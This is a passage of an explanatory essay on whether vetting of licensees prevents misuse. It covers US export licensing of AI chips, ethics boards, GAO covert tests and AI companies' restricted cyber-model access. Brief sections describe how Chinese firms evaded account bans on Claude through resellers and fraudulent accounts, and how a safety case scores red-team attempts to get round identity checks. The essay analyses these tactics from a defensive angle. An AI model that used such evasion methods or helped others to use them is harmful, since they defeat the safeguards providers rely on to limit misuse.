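# Do End-Use Reviews of Downstream Licensees Prevent Misuse?

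## What an end-use review is and who carries one out

An end-use review is a case-by-case decision on who may use a powerful technology and for what, sometimes followed by checks on how they use it. Governments carry out these reviews before they let companies export advanced chips and other goods with both civilian and military uses. Universities do something similar before their researchers run studies on people. AI companies have recently begun doing this for models so good at finding software security holes that criminals would want them as much as defenders do.

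A licensor, the body that grants access to a technology under conditions, often has good reason to share the technology with some users but not all. Vetting each user is one way to do this, and it lets officials and companies defend a release that might otherwise look reckless. That defence depends on vetting to keep out people who would misuse the technology, or at least to catch those who do.

An export licence for AI chips can depend partly on end-use review. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses, changed its policy on selling certain chips to China and Macau. Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI models, had until then faced a presumption of denial, meaning that applications would normally be refused. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced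 Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case decisions on the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Several of the things an applicant must certify concern American supply rather than misuse, for instance that US customers will not wait longer for their orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers receive. A narrower set of requirements concerns end use. The applicant must certify that the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and must provide a list of remote users who are based in, or have owners in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. In the press release, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who announced the change, called this selling "under controlled conditions".

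### The terms

The Chinese company that buys the chips is a downstream licensee, meaning someone who receives a technology under the licensor's conditions, or receives it from someone who did. (In export law, the "licensee" is normally the exporter, who holds the licence, rather than the foreign buyer.) The end use is what the technology is ultimately used for, and the end user is whoever ultimately uses it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General instructions for license applications* (2011) reserves the term "end user" for the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods, which excludes freight agents and other intermediaries. That definition fits a machine tool better than a chip in a data centre, where one company receives the hardware but many others may use it over the internet. This is the reason for the list of remote users.

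Diversion means passing a licensed item to a user, place or purpose that the licensor did not approve. When deciding on an application, a reviewer can make a false approval, which lets a misuser through, or a false refusal, which turns an honest applicant away. Diversion can occur without a false approval. An honest buyer may resell the chips two years later because business has gone badly, and vetting at the start could not have found a plan that did not yet exist.

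### One application, from form to penalty

Suppose an American server maker wants to sell H200 machines to a cloud company in Shanghai. The seller fills in the application, giving the name and address of the purchaser, any go-between, the company that will receive the machines and the end user. It also describes the end use. Under the federal instructions for the form, eCFR's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748*, answers such as "research" or "scientific uses" are too vague. Much of the information on the form therefore comes from the buyer, through a seller who wants the sale. But avoiding questions does not protect the seller, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts.

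Officials at the bureau then look at the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence they hold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* gives them nine days to approve the application, announce an intention to deny it, send it back or pass it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend an answer, and any that doesn't reply is treated as having no objection. Disagreements can go through three committees to the President. The process should take no more than 90 days, but the count can be paused for a pre-licence check. In this check, officials try to establish who the buyer is and whether the application is true, typically by visiting. If the buyer or its government blocks the check, officials also take that into account. If the bureau intends to deny an application, it sends the applicant a letter with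 the legal basis, the reasons (as far as secrecy allows) and any changes that might allow approval. The applicant has 20 days to reply.

The other departments see less at this point than the procedure suggests. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reports that the bureau writes risk reports on foreign companies but stores them on a classified site that few people in other departments can open. Some officials told the auditors they had at times recommended denial just to start a formal dispute, because everyone gets the fuller file in a dispute.

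An approved licence covers only the items, end uses and parties in the application, and conditions can narrow it further. The departments tend to add conditions when certain technologies are going to China. The exporter must send these conditions in writing to the parties they bind and, if the licence requires it, obtain a written acknowledgement. The Shanghai company therefore learns its duties from its supplier, not the US government. Defense Department officials complained to GAO that the bureau had deleted some conditions without consulting the department, after an interagency committee had agreed on them. The bureau replied that the conditions it removed either repeated assurances the exporter had already given or concerned items and uses that were not part of the transaction.

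Before the machines leave, an independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips. The test shows what the chips can do, but not who will use them. After delivery, the bureau relies on records and on post-shipment verification, in which officials visit to check whether the buyer is using the goods as the licence allows.

If something turns out to be wrong, the bureau can respond in several ways. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue. Officials can revoke any licence without notice, and can order a shipment already on its way to be returned or unloaded at a port of call. They can seek criminal or administrative penalties, and they can put a foreign company on the Entity List, a register of parties whose access to US exports the government restricts. A company on that list will have trouble buying more chips, but it keeps the ones it already has.

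### Four families of review

Other licensors run the same stages with different people, and some leave stages out.

| Family | Who reviews | What the reviewer sees before approval | What the reviewer sees afterwards | What the licensor can take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | A government agency, with other departments | Named parties, stated end use, intelligence, sometimes the buyer's premises | Records, sometimes the buyer's premises again | Future shipments and goods in transit |
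| Ethics board | A committee, usually at a university | The study plan, its risks, what participants will be told | Mostly what the researcher reports | Permission to continue the study |
| Restricted AI model access | The company that runs the model | Identity, organisation, description of the work | Use of the model, if the company keeps the data | Access to the model |
| Behavioural-use licence | Usually nobody | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, unless misuse becomes public | Legal permission, but not the copy |

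Ethics boards, the committees that must approve research on people before it starts, are the loosest fit. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), they make sure that researchers keep the risks to participants low and tell them enough to consent. Most sit at universities, some are independent of the institutions whose research they review, and two federal bodies inspect them. A board does not normally hand over a technology, and it protects people inside the study, whereas export officials worry about people far from the transaction. The comparison is still useful because both have much the same central task, which is to decide how far to believe the written purpose given by someone who wants approval.

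AI companies came to the same task because they often cannot tell the purpose of a request from its wording. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "Find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an intruder who wants to exploit them. The company therefore looks at who is asking. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak Access. According to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation submits a form, passes a check of its business identity and receives a decision. If it is approved, its administrators switch on the more permissive settings for approved users and projects. The programme's terms forbid customers to share their credentials with outsiders and let OpenAI suspend or end access at its own discretion. Anthropic runs a comparable scheme, described in its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*,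 in which applicants supply details of their organisation, a description of its security work and an attestation about its security controls.

Behavioural-use licences, by contrast, include the written conditions of an end-use review but none of its other parts. Such a licence lets anyone use a model or code except for listed purposes. The best-known family is Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, promoted by a volunteer initiative of the same name. Anyone who modifies or repackages a model must keep the restrictions in force. Under the licence of BigScience, a research collaboration that released a large language model in 2022, a recipient may pass the model on or host it for others only if the recipient writes the same restrictions into an enforceable agreement. However many times the model is passed on, no one has to ask who the next user is or what that user wants. A developer can do some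 vetting by putting a request form in front of the download, but the licence does not depend on it.

### What a licensor can take back

The last column of the table probably matters most, because it determines how serious a false approval is. Once a chip has arrived, or someone has downloaded a model with open weights (trained parameters that anyone can copy and run without the developer), the licensor has no practical way to recall it. The licensor can still punish the licensee or refuse its next request, but any other safeguard has to come before delivery, when the reviewer knows least about what the licensee will do. Responsible AI Licenses acknowledges that AI developers who release code or data may have to give up control over how others apply it.

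With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can log the use and cut it off. A mistaken approval then does damage only until someone notices, and a provider can reasonably approve people an export official would hesitate to approve. But the user keeps anything already obtained, such as working code for breaking into a system. The provider also sees less when customers arrange for it to store none of their data or reach the model through another company's platform. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that the company might limit its more permissive models in both situations. Anthropic requires data retention for its programme.

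The H200 policy awkwardly mixes the two cases. A Chinese cloud company that rents out its chips is itself a host, so it can monitor its customers and disconnect them. The US government cannot, because the hardware is in Shanghai, which leaves the power to end access with the company under review. The policy therefore relies heavily on the certification about customer screening, and it matters that the American seller makes that certification.

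### Four meanings of "prevent"

People who say that reviews prevent misuse may mean any of four effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The plainest way a review can prevent misuse is by refusing a misuser. Refusals leave records, but these don't show whether the applicant was planning misuse, so a count of denials includes both misusers and legitimate applicants refused by mistake. The records also don't show what the applicant did next. If a refused misuser obtains a substitute elsewhere, which is called displacement, the licensor has kept its own product from being misused, but the misuse may still go ahead.

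Deterrence works earlier, because someone who expects an identity check, or a prison sentence for lying on the form, may never apply. This could well be the largest of the four effects, but it is also the hardest to measure because people who are deterred leave no application to count.

After approval, a licensor may catch misuse before it does much harm. To do so, the licensor needs to see some of what the licensee is doing, which is realistic for a hosted model, depends on inspections and luck for a chip, and is close to hopeless for open weights. Or the licensor may only stop misuse from continuing, by revoking a licence or closing an account once the harm is under way. This is worth doing, but it achieves much less than the word "prevent" suggests.

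Official statistics do not always separate preventing violations from responding to them. One of the workload measures that the export bureau gave to GAO combines actions "resulting in a deterrence or prevention of a violation" with cases that ended in charges. Its examples are detained exports, seized shipments and warning letters. Seizing a shipment keeps the goods from leaving the country, whereas a warning letter generally goes to someone who appears to have broken the rules already.

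OpenAI claims less for its vetting. In *Request Daybreak Access*, its application page for organisations, it writes that its identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and that they reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much of the reduction comes from rejecting or deterring people, and how much from filters and monitoring that would have worked just as well on unvetted users.

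## How much misuse a review can stop: the arithmetic

OpenAI's caveat raises the question of how many misusers vetting stops and how many get through. A small model can show which quantities matter most and how they interact, but all its numbers are invented, so it can't estimate any real licensor's record.

Suppose N people or organisations apply for access, and a share b of them intend misuse. Reviewers refuse a share d of those misusers and, by mistake, a share f of the honest applicants. After approval, each licensee faces a chance c that someone inspects what it is doing. If the licensee is a misuser, the inspection reveals this with chance q. The number of misusers who get in and stay undetected is then:

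N × b × (1 − d) × (1 − c × q)

A hypothetical licensor has 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 (1%) intend misuse. Reviewers refuse 60% of the misusers (60) and 5% of the 9,900 honest applicants (495), so 40 misusers are approved. Inspectors then visit 1% of the 9,445 licensees, or about 94, and detect misuse in 80% of their visits to misusers. On average they find 0.32 misusers, or about one every three years if the figures describe a year's applications. The review before approval therefore accounts for nearly all the misusers this licensor stops.

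### Why most refusals hit honest applicants

Of the 555 applicants whom the reviewers refuse, only 60 are misusers, or about 11%. The reviewers are twelve times as likely to refuse a misuser as an honest applicant, but honest applicants outnumber misusers 99 to 1, so refusing 5% of them produces more refusals than refusing 60% of misusers. This is the base-rate problem, and it eases only when misusers make up more of the applicants. The table keeps d at 60% and f at 5%.

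| Share of applicants who intend misuse | Misusers refused | Honest applicants refused | Misusers approved | Misusers as a share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | about 500 | 4 | 1% |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 40 | 11% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 400 | 57% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 92% |

So a licensor's refusals look most justified when it is also approving the most misusers.

More suspicious reviewers would refuse more misusers, but also more honest people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study of lie-detector tests for staff at US Energy Department laboratories, illustrates this trade-off with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The example assumes a test more accurate than the research on polygraphs supports. If examiners set the test to catch most of the spies, 8 of them fail, along with 1,598 loyal employees.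 If they set it to protect loyal employees, only 39 of those employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

An appendix to that study, the National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, gives the number of false alarms per hit. When 1% of the people tested are guilty, the same hypothetical test produces 7 false alarms per hit if it catches half the guilty, and 21 if it catches 80%. The invented reviewers catch 60% with about 8 false refusals per hit. That is slightly better than the test would do, so the example is fairly generous to them.

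Doctors manage similar error rates by following a cheap test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council recommended that, if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. A licensor can do the same. If it investigated all 555 doubtful applicants, and the investigation cleared 90% of the honest ones and 10% of the misusers, it would refuse 54 misusers and about 50 honest applicants. This would be much fairer to honest applicants, but it would approve six more misusers and would not catch the 40 who passed the first review.

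Those 40 may also be the ones who matter most. A single figure for d doesn't show differences between misusers, and the National Research Council worried that serious security threats had the strongest incentive and the most resources to learn how to beat the test. In the extreme case, reviewers could reach a d of 60% by refusing all 60 misusers who prepared badly and approving all 40 who prepared well.

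### Looking again after approval

Suppose instead that the licensor hosts the technology and logs its use continuously. The licensor can then monitor every licensee, so c is 100%, but automated monitoring is less thorough than a visit, so suppose q is 50%. The licensor would find 20 of the 40 approved misusers instead of 0.32. Without monitoring, reviewers would have to refuse 80% of misusers at the application stage to leave as few undetected, and they would wrongly refuse more legitimate applicants as a result.

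The formula leaves out harm done before detection and mistakes about honest licensees. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,405 honest licensees, the licensor would have to sort 94 false alarms from the 20 real cases.

Since c and q multiply each other, a licensor that raises only one of them may gain little. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested something close to an increase in c alone. Olken, an economist, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, and randomly chose some to be told in advance that government auditors would definitely come. The usual chance was about 4%. His own engineers then dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what each road had cost and compared that with what the village had reported. Missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Combating Corruption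 in Community Development in Indonesia*.

That is a real improvement, and it came from an audit agency that many people considered corrupt. But the auditors visited essentially every warned village, and almost a fifth of the money still went missing. Olken attributes this to the auditors mostly finding procedural faults and seldom proof of theft. In the model's terms, c was close to 100% and q was low. An inspector has much the same problem if they can confirm that a machine is in the right building but can't tell what it has been computing.

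### Trying again

The calculation so far covers only one attempt per misuser. Suppose reviewers refuse a misuser 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the misuser has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. At the 60% refusal rate used earlier, the misuser has a 64% chance after only two attempts. To keep the chance of success below 10% over ten attempts, reviewers would have to refuse each attempt about 99% of the time.

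How much it matters that some misusers get through depends on how the harm is spread among them. If each misuser does a little damage, refusing 60 out of 100 removes about 60% of it, and a few who get in on a later attempt reduce that figure only slightly. If one misuser could do most of the damage, for instance by releasing a pathogen or publishing a copy of a restricted model, the main concern is whether anyone gets through. With 100 such misusers trying once each, even a 99% refusal rate leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and repeated attempts bring that chance closer to 100%.

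Real attempts are rarely independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can err in either direction. A refused applicant may learn from the refusal. When US export officials intend to deny an application, they send a letter explaining why and what might change their minds, which is fair to honest companies but also helps dishonest ones. On the other hand, a licensor that recognises a returning applicant can make the second attempt much harder than the first.

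AI companies already face repeated attempts at misuse on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude as training material for their own models. The companies went through resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When banned accounts are replaced this way, the refusal rate per account matters very little. Anthropic detected the campaigns through links between accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, and now passes such indicators to other AI companies and cloud providers.

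*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) also uses behaviour to detect people who return under new names, based on 8,551 pairs of banned and replacement accounts on Wikipedia. The data can include only evaders whom someone had identified, so the best-disguised returns are probably missing.

A misuser can also take the same application to a different reviewer. In 1998 US health inspectors reported a few cases of researchers who disliked one ethics board's review and switched to another board without telling the new board about the first. The inspectors recommended requiring disclosure of earlier reviews. According to its withdrawal notice (2006), the Food and Drug Administration dropped the idea because most of the 55 comments it received came from people with little or no first-hand knowledge of the practice, and because many commenters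 feared extra work. The comments are weak evidence that the practice is rare, because a board that doesn't know about an earlier refusal can't report it.

Even a check that a determined person can eventually pass has some value, because passing it takes time. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build their model of hosted AI on this idea. Testers try to get harmful answers out of the system, and whenever the provider would have banned them, they add to their score the time it would take to get round the identity check and open a new account. The expected yearly harm is

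a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of serious attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time would-be misusers are willing to spend. Safeguards work by delaying success. If a ban costs 50 hours and most misusers give up after 40, it stops most of them, although any of them could have got round it.

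This model describes a ban better than a fixed refusal rate does, but it has limits. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It covers novices with less than $30,000 whose project takes more than two weeks, and they say the approach is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to do serious harm. It also uses a fixed number of attempts per year, so it doesn't account for people whom the safeguards discourage from starting.

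### When a penalty deters

Deterrence could make the 40 approved misusers harmless without anyone finding them. The usual way to analyse it comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose essay *Crime and Punishment* (1968) applied the ordinary economics of choice to crime. A rational cheat compares the gain from misuse with the expected penalty, and holds back when

c × q × penalty > gain

If inspectors visit 1% of licensees and succeed 80% of the time, c × q is 0.8%, so the penalty must exceed 125 times the gain to deter misuse. With the monitoring figures, c × q is 50%, so the penalty only has to exceed twice the gain.

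US export penalties are far below 125 times the gain on a large deal. *Penalties*, a page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists the maximum administrative fine as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Suppose a company makes an extra $1 million by diverting a $10 million shipment. Deterring it would take a penalty of $125 million, but the maximum fine for that violation is $20 million. The fixed $374,474 is large enough only when the gain is below about $3,000.

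The bureau sometimes imposes the maximum. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlawful exports to China. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that this amount reflects the limit of twice the transactions' value. That implies exports worth about $126 million. At the model's invented odds, the expected fine would have been $2 million, or 1.6% of sales, which many companies would accept as a cost. In testimony to Congress that month, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) acknowledged that diversion was outpacing its enforcement resources and urged another look at the "deterrence structure", including the cap.

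A higher cap might achieve less than the formula suggests. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) points out that bankruptcy and limited liability restrict what a company can lose, and that authorities hesitate to impose fines that would hurt innocent employees or customers. In the paper's theoretical model, shareholders who profit from misconduct can also respond to bigger fines by changing managers' pay so that misconduct stays attractive. Discounts for companies that report themselves may raise the chance of discovery, but they also lower the penalty, and Admati and colleagues show that a deep enough discount can increase total harm.

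Violators can also face penalties besides fines. Export crimes can bring up to 20 years in prison, which an individual may fear far more than a company fears a fine. The bureau can also bar a violator from all trade in goods under its rules, for up to ten years after certain convictions. For a company that depends on American technology, losing future access could be the largest part of the penalty. If that loss were worth 100 times the gain, the other penalties would need to add only 25 times the gain. A front company set up for a single purchase has no future access to lose, so the threat of a ban is most effective against established businesses.

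Stricter treatment of past violators may have a similar effect. The economist Winston Harrington used this idea in 1988 to explain why companies often obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* summarises the puzzle. A company may comply to stay out of the group that inspectors watch closely. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports a laboratory test in which people responded, but less sharply than the theory predicts.

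People also misjudge the odds of an audit. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with Uruguay's tax authority, which sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. The real chance of an audit was about 11.7%, but surveyed firms that had received no information about audits put it at 40.7% on average. Letters stating the audit chance and the penalty raised value-added tax payments by about 7% over the following year, compared with a plain letter, even though they lowered firms' estimates of the risk. Firms told of a higher chance or penalty paid no more than those told of a lower one. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the letters worked because the reminder of audits frightened people. By the second year, the effect had halved and was no longer statistically significant.

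So rare inspections can deter more than the formula implies, at least among ordinary businesses that never test the system. This does not hold for a smuggling network that places a small order to see what happens. Similarly, the National Research Council thought polygraph tests probably deter some people because they believe in them, but it warned that the same belief can lead officials to relax other precautions.

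Deterrence also makes a review's refusals look less accurate. If the review deterred half of the 100 misusers from applying, reviewers would refuse 30 misusers and the same 495 honest applicants, so the share of justified refusals would fall from 11% to 6%.

### Displacement

If half of the 60 refused misusers find a substitute, the refusals prevent 30 misuses. The licensor then makes 16.5 false refusals for each misuse prevented, instead of about 8. Expelling misusers after approval likewise prevents less misuse if some of them find a substitute.

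The substitute can be a different kind of misconduct as well as a different product. In Olken's villages, officials who knew that auditors were coming gave more project jobs to their own relatives, which suggests that some of them replaced one form of corruption with another. A misuser who ends up with a slower chip or a weaker model may do less damage, so a careful estimate would discount the review's benefit by the share of harm that remains, not by the number of people who find a substitute.

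Clymer and colleagues account for substitutes by subtracting a baseline, the harm that people would cause if the AI system didn't exist. When good substitutes are easy to get, releasing the technology adds little risk, and vetting its users prevents little misuse. A licensor therefore can't consistently argue both that its product is harmless because substitutes are easy to get and that its vetting prevents a great deal of harm.

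### What inspection figures measure

Licensors that inspect often report how many visits found a violation, but this figure can differ greatly from the rate of misuse because it depends on which licensees they visit. In the model, 40 of the 9,445 licensees, or 0.4%, are misusers. Suppose inspectors make their 94 visits to the licensees who look most suspicious, and 10 of these are misusers. They detect 8, so the violation rate is 8.5%, about twenty times the true rate of misuse. If they visited licensees at random instead, they would have about a 73% chance of detecting no misusers that year, and the licensor could present that as a perfect record while 40 misusers carried on.

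Targeting therefore raises the figure and concealment lowers it. Random selection removes the distortion from targeting but not from concealment, because an inspector can't count misuse that a licensee has hidden successfully. The licensor needs an independent way to estimate q, as Olken had with his road samples.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. After the collapse, new auditors, regulators, investors and journalists scrutinized the firm's former clients much more closely, whether or not anyone suspected them of fraud. This uncovered three times as much fraud as in other companies, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. Dyck and colleagues infer that only about a third of corporate fraud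 comes to light in normal times. The true share may be even lower, since the closer scrutiny must have missed some cases too.

A licensor could create the same comparison deliberately by inspecting one random group of licensees much more thoroughly than usual and another random group in the ordinary way. If the thorough inspections found three times as much misuse, the ordinary ones would be missing at least two-thirds of it.

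## Reviewing the application: identity and stated purpose

The calculations above used a made-up figure for the share of misusers that reviewers refuse, 60%. Few real licensors know their own figure, because misusers who get through have every reason to keep quiet. The closest thing to a measurement is a covert test, in which investigators submit a fictitious application to see whether a review catches it. GAO, the congressional audit office, has run several of these tests on ethics boards and on licensing for radioactive materials.

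Before approving an applicant, reviewers judge whether it is who it claims to be and whether its stated purpose is acceptable. Someone with a telephone and a search engine can check many identities, but judging a purpose usually takes a person who knows the field well enough to notice what an application leaves out. In the covert tests, some reviewers did one of these jobs well and didn't attempt the other.

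### What an ethics board sees and decides

A researcher who wants to study people sends an ethics board a protocol (the detailed study plan), the forms for participants to read and sign, and often evidence of the team's qualifications. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes the American procedure. A board has at least five members from different backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and nobody with a conflict of interest should sit on it. Members must be satisfied that risks are low, that participants give informed consent, that any remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and knowledge, and that the researchers will protect participants' privacy.

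The board can approve the study, demand changes or reject it. By law, a trial of an experimental drug or device can't start until the researchers have made any changes the board demanded and the board has approved the revised study. The board must then review it again at least once a year, and more often if the risks are high.

English research ethics committees work in much the same way. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, describe a system of 67 committees, each with up to 18 members, both experts and lay people. A committee meets monthly, considers about six studies in four hours and invites the researchers to answer questions. It usually gives a "provisional" opinion with a list of changes, so most of the work goes into altering studies rather than refusing them.

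Very little of the review goes into establishing who the applicant is. None of the American requirements Kutz lists is about whether the researcher or company is genuine. The English committees do consider the suitability of the applicant and staff, as one of ten headings on their review form.

### A fictitious device and three boards

In the test that Kutz describes, GAO's investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher to run its trial and a device that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The device resembled several of the Food and Drug Administration's published examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent the trial's protocol to three independent boards.

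One board approved the trial by seven votes to none, and its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The board asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, and the investigators supplied one. The application falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device for sale. The board accepted this claim as a reason to skip the risk assessment, although a quick search of the agency's public database would have shown no such clearance.

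The other two boards asked questions that the investigators couldn't answer. One wanted the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. GAO withdrew both applications. When investigators later interviewed them, a member of one board called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said his colleagues had voted unanimously to reject it.

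Two of the three boards caught the bad purpose and refused, but none questioned the researcher's fake CV or medical licence. The two that refused seem to have believed that the company existed. This suggests that an expert reading of the plan can partly make up for a missing identity check, because an impostor who doesn't know the field will struggle with detailed questions, though it wouldn't help against an impostor who was also a competent surgeon.

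GAO tested only three boards and picked ones whose initial paperwork looked light, so the single approval can't show how often boards fail. But a dishonest company would choose its board in the same way, so the test gives some indication of what such a company could expect. According to GAO's 2023 report on ethics boards, the board that approved the trial later agreed to take on no new studies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, and then closed.

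The health department did worse than the boards. Organisations that want federal money for research on people must first get the department's approval of an "assurance", a written promise to follow the federal rules. The assurance also names the ethics board that will review the research. GAO invented a company and a board, and the department approved the company's assurance naming that board, although the law required it to consider whether the board was adequate. Officials told Kutz that they checked whether forms were complete, but not whether they were true. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, or roughly ten each per working day.

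The officials argued that a false statement would probably come to light later, when the company applied for funding. That answer is insufficient because people also use the assurance for other purposes. One of the boards that turned down the device told GAO that the assurance number had made the company look credible, since it meant the department had recognised the company. The board had treated a form that no one had verified as evidence. The department has since added a notice to its website warning that neither a registration nor an assurance means that it has assessed a board's competence.

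A real medical research company sent GAO's fictitious board a plan to add a clinic to an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery, and five more companies enquired. The trial had private funding and used no products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, so under the rules at the time the board could have let the work begin without registering with any federal agency.

### On paper or in person

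Documents are the easiest thing for an impostor to supply. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) tests of radioactive-material licensing give some idea of what changes when an official also visits the applicant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American hospitals, construction firms and laboratories to hold radioactive sources, though in most states it has handed this job to the state government. One worry is that somebody could obtain radioactive material for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter it.

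Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, report on two almost identical applications from fictitious companies. NRC handled one by post, fax and telephone, and sent a licence about four weeks after receiving the application. An examiner had asked the company to certify that it would return its equipment to its office between jobs, and the company did so although it had no office. The other application went to a state that always visits new applicants. The investigators withdrew it when the examiner there said she would inspect the premises.

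NRC's guidance listed a site visit among 12 possible ways to screen a new applicant, but an examiner who saw no reason for suspicion could skip all 12, including an internet search for the company's name. Since the checks were the main way to find a reason for suspicion, the guidance in effect let examiners trust any application that looked tidy.

The NRC suspended its licensing programme as soon as it learned of the result. It promised in a public statement (NRC, 2007) to visit new applicants for such licences or have them come in and prove that they were genuine.

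In 2015, GAO tested the new procedure with three more fictitious companies, this time renting premises for each but leaving them empty. GAO's 2016 report *Nuclear Security* says that site visits prevented two of the companies from getting a licence. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that officials found inadequate safety facilities at both sites and gaps in both applications. In the third case, a state official visited the empty building, accepted the company's assurances and handed over the licence before leaving. The state allows its reviewers to do this, but it later concluded that this one hadn't followed all of its procedures.

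| GAO report | Who decided | What the decision rested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | NRC | Documents and telephone calls | Licence |
| 2007 | A state | Announcement of a site visit | GAO withdrew |
| 2016 | NRC regional office | Site visit | No licence |
| 2016 | A state | Site visit | No licence |
| 2016 | Another state | Site visit | Licence |

Three of the four applications that involved a visit, or the announcement of one, failed, and the only one that officials judged on paper succeeded. These numbers are far too small to give a rate, because three out of four is compatible with visits stopping anywhere from about 19% to 99% of such applications. The reasons for each outcome are more informative. To pass a visit, an impostor has to pay for things that an honest company already has, such as a workshop, safe storage and staff who can answer questions. GAO chose not to pay for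 most of these, and an official who looked carefully could see that they were missing.

The failed visit shows that going to the site isn't enough. An official who brings the licence with him has probably already half decided to grant it. After the test, NRC told the states to stop presuming during licensing that applicants were acting in good faith, which is an awkward instruction for examiners who mostly deal with honest hospitals and builders.

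A better-funded impostor could have furnished the building, so visits are of limited use against front companies in the chip trade, which may have real offices. A visit also cannot reveal what a genuine company secretly intends to do.

### Who checks the approval

The 2016 test also showed that a careful review achieves little if the seller can't tell what the reviewer approved. After obtaining its one genuine licence, GAO used an altered copy to get sellers to agree to supply more material than the licence allowed.

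In a later test, GAO used forged licences instead of applying for one. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American sellers accepted the forgeries and shipped radioactive material, which GAO refused on delivery. A third order failed because someone recognised the licence as fraudulent, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. This didn't test whether NRC's examiners had improved, but it shows that an applicant who expects to fail the review may be able to bypass it by forging a licence.

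The obvious remedy is to make sellers check each licence with the authority that issued it. GAO recommended this in 2016 for the quantities involved. NRC's staff advised against it in 2017, but the agency supported it in December 2021, and a year later the staff sent the commissioners a draft rule. The rule would also have tightened the checks on whether applicants are genuine. It failed in March 2024, when the commissioners announced that they were "unable to reach a decision", and the Federal Register (2024) recorded its end the following month. GAO's page on the 2022 report lists no further action on the recommendation as of March 2026. NRC has also postponed work on licences that are harder to forge, and now expects to finish it in early 2027.

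NRC's main defence is that these quantities are not very dangerous. In its 2007 statement, it compared the radiation from the bomb GAO had described to that from a CAT scan of the chest and stomach. In its 2022 report, GAO argued that if someone used such a quantity in a dirty bomb, evacuation, clean-up and other economic effects could cost billions of dollars even if the radiation injured few people. These claims can both be true, so how much checking is worthwhile depends on which harm the licensor is trying to prevent. After three tests, NRC and GAO still don't agree on that.

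### When reviewers disagree

The three boards in the 2009 test read the same protocol and came to opposite conclusions. English committees disagree often enough that the Health Research Authority, which coordinates them, studies the problem. A few times a year it asks up to about twenty committees to review a real application that has already been through the system. Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes from two of these exercises, then applied the same method to a "mystery shopper" study, in which a research team submitted its trial to 12 committees that didn't know they were in an experiment.

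| Study under review | Committees | Opinions | Average share of a committee's points that at least half the committees raised |
|---|---|---|---|
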